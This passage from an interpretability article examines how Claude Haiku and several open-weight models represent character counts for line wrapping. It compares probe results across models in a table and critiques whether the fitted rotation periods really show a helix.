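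The curves are much flatter by the point where Haiku predicts whether the line will break. The characters remaining and the length of the next token occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary distinguished tokens followed by a line break from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where guessing would score 0.5. The model therefore seems to use strong curvature for comparing large counts, but not for predicting the break, where the numbers are small.

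### The same curve in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the character-count curve in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and trained a linear probe on each layer. Gemma 2 9B predicted 77.9% of line breaks correctly, Pythia-410m 63.8% and Qwen3-8B 62.5%. The GPT-2 models predicted only 12.3% to 19.7%, so a clean helix for token positions doesn't ensure that a model counts characters well.

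| Model | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer of best probe | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

The models with accurate probes had smooth, ordered curves, as in Haiku. Sinii and Balagansky also found features active over limited ranges of counts, with peaks spread over almost the whole line. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the directions of these features were enough to reproduce most of the curve.

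The open models differed from Haiku. None reached its probe accuracy, and their best layers were never among the first two. Three components explained most of the variance in nearly all of them, while the fourth to sixth components were less regular. These shares are for averages over many tokens, which can look clean even when individual vectors are noisy. In Gemma 3 4B, three components explain 98.2% of the variance of the averages, but the probe's $R^2$ on individual tokens is only 0.491.

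Part of the disagreement may come from using only one line width. When every line has room for 150 characters, the character count also determines how many characters remain. A probe for the count can therefore use the model's representation of the characters remaining, which Haiku computes later. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the line width.

The web version from T-Tech, where Sinii and Balagansky work, also measures rotation in the first two components. A straight-line fit of angle against count gives periods of 154.2 to 155.1 characters for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 0.98. According to the article, this period matches the line length.

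That match is weak evidence for a helix, because a smooth path with no built-in rotation gives a similar result. For an ideal random walk over 150 counts, the same fit gives a period of about 184 characters and an $R^2$ of 0.98. If the walk returns to its starting point, the period is exactly 150. Llama's path turns through only about 290°, so it does not complete the one turn that the fitted period implies. Wrapping the text at 75 characters and at 300 would show whether the period stays at 155 or changes with the line width.

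Sinii and Balagansky describe their probe results as correlational. They did not delete the curve's directions or substitute other counts, although public weights would allow both. The causal evidence for a character-count curve therefore still comes from Haiku, whose weights Anthropic has not released.
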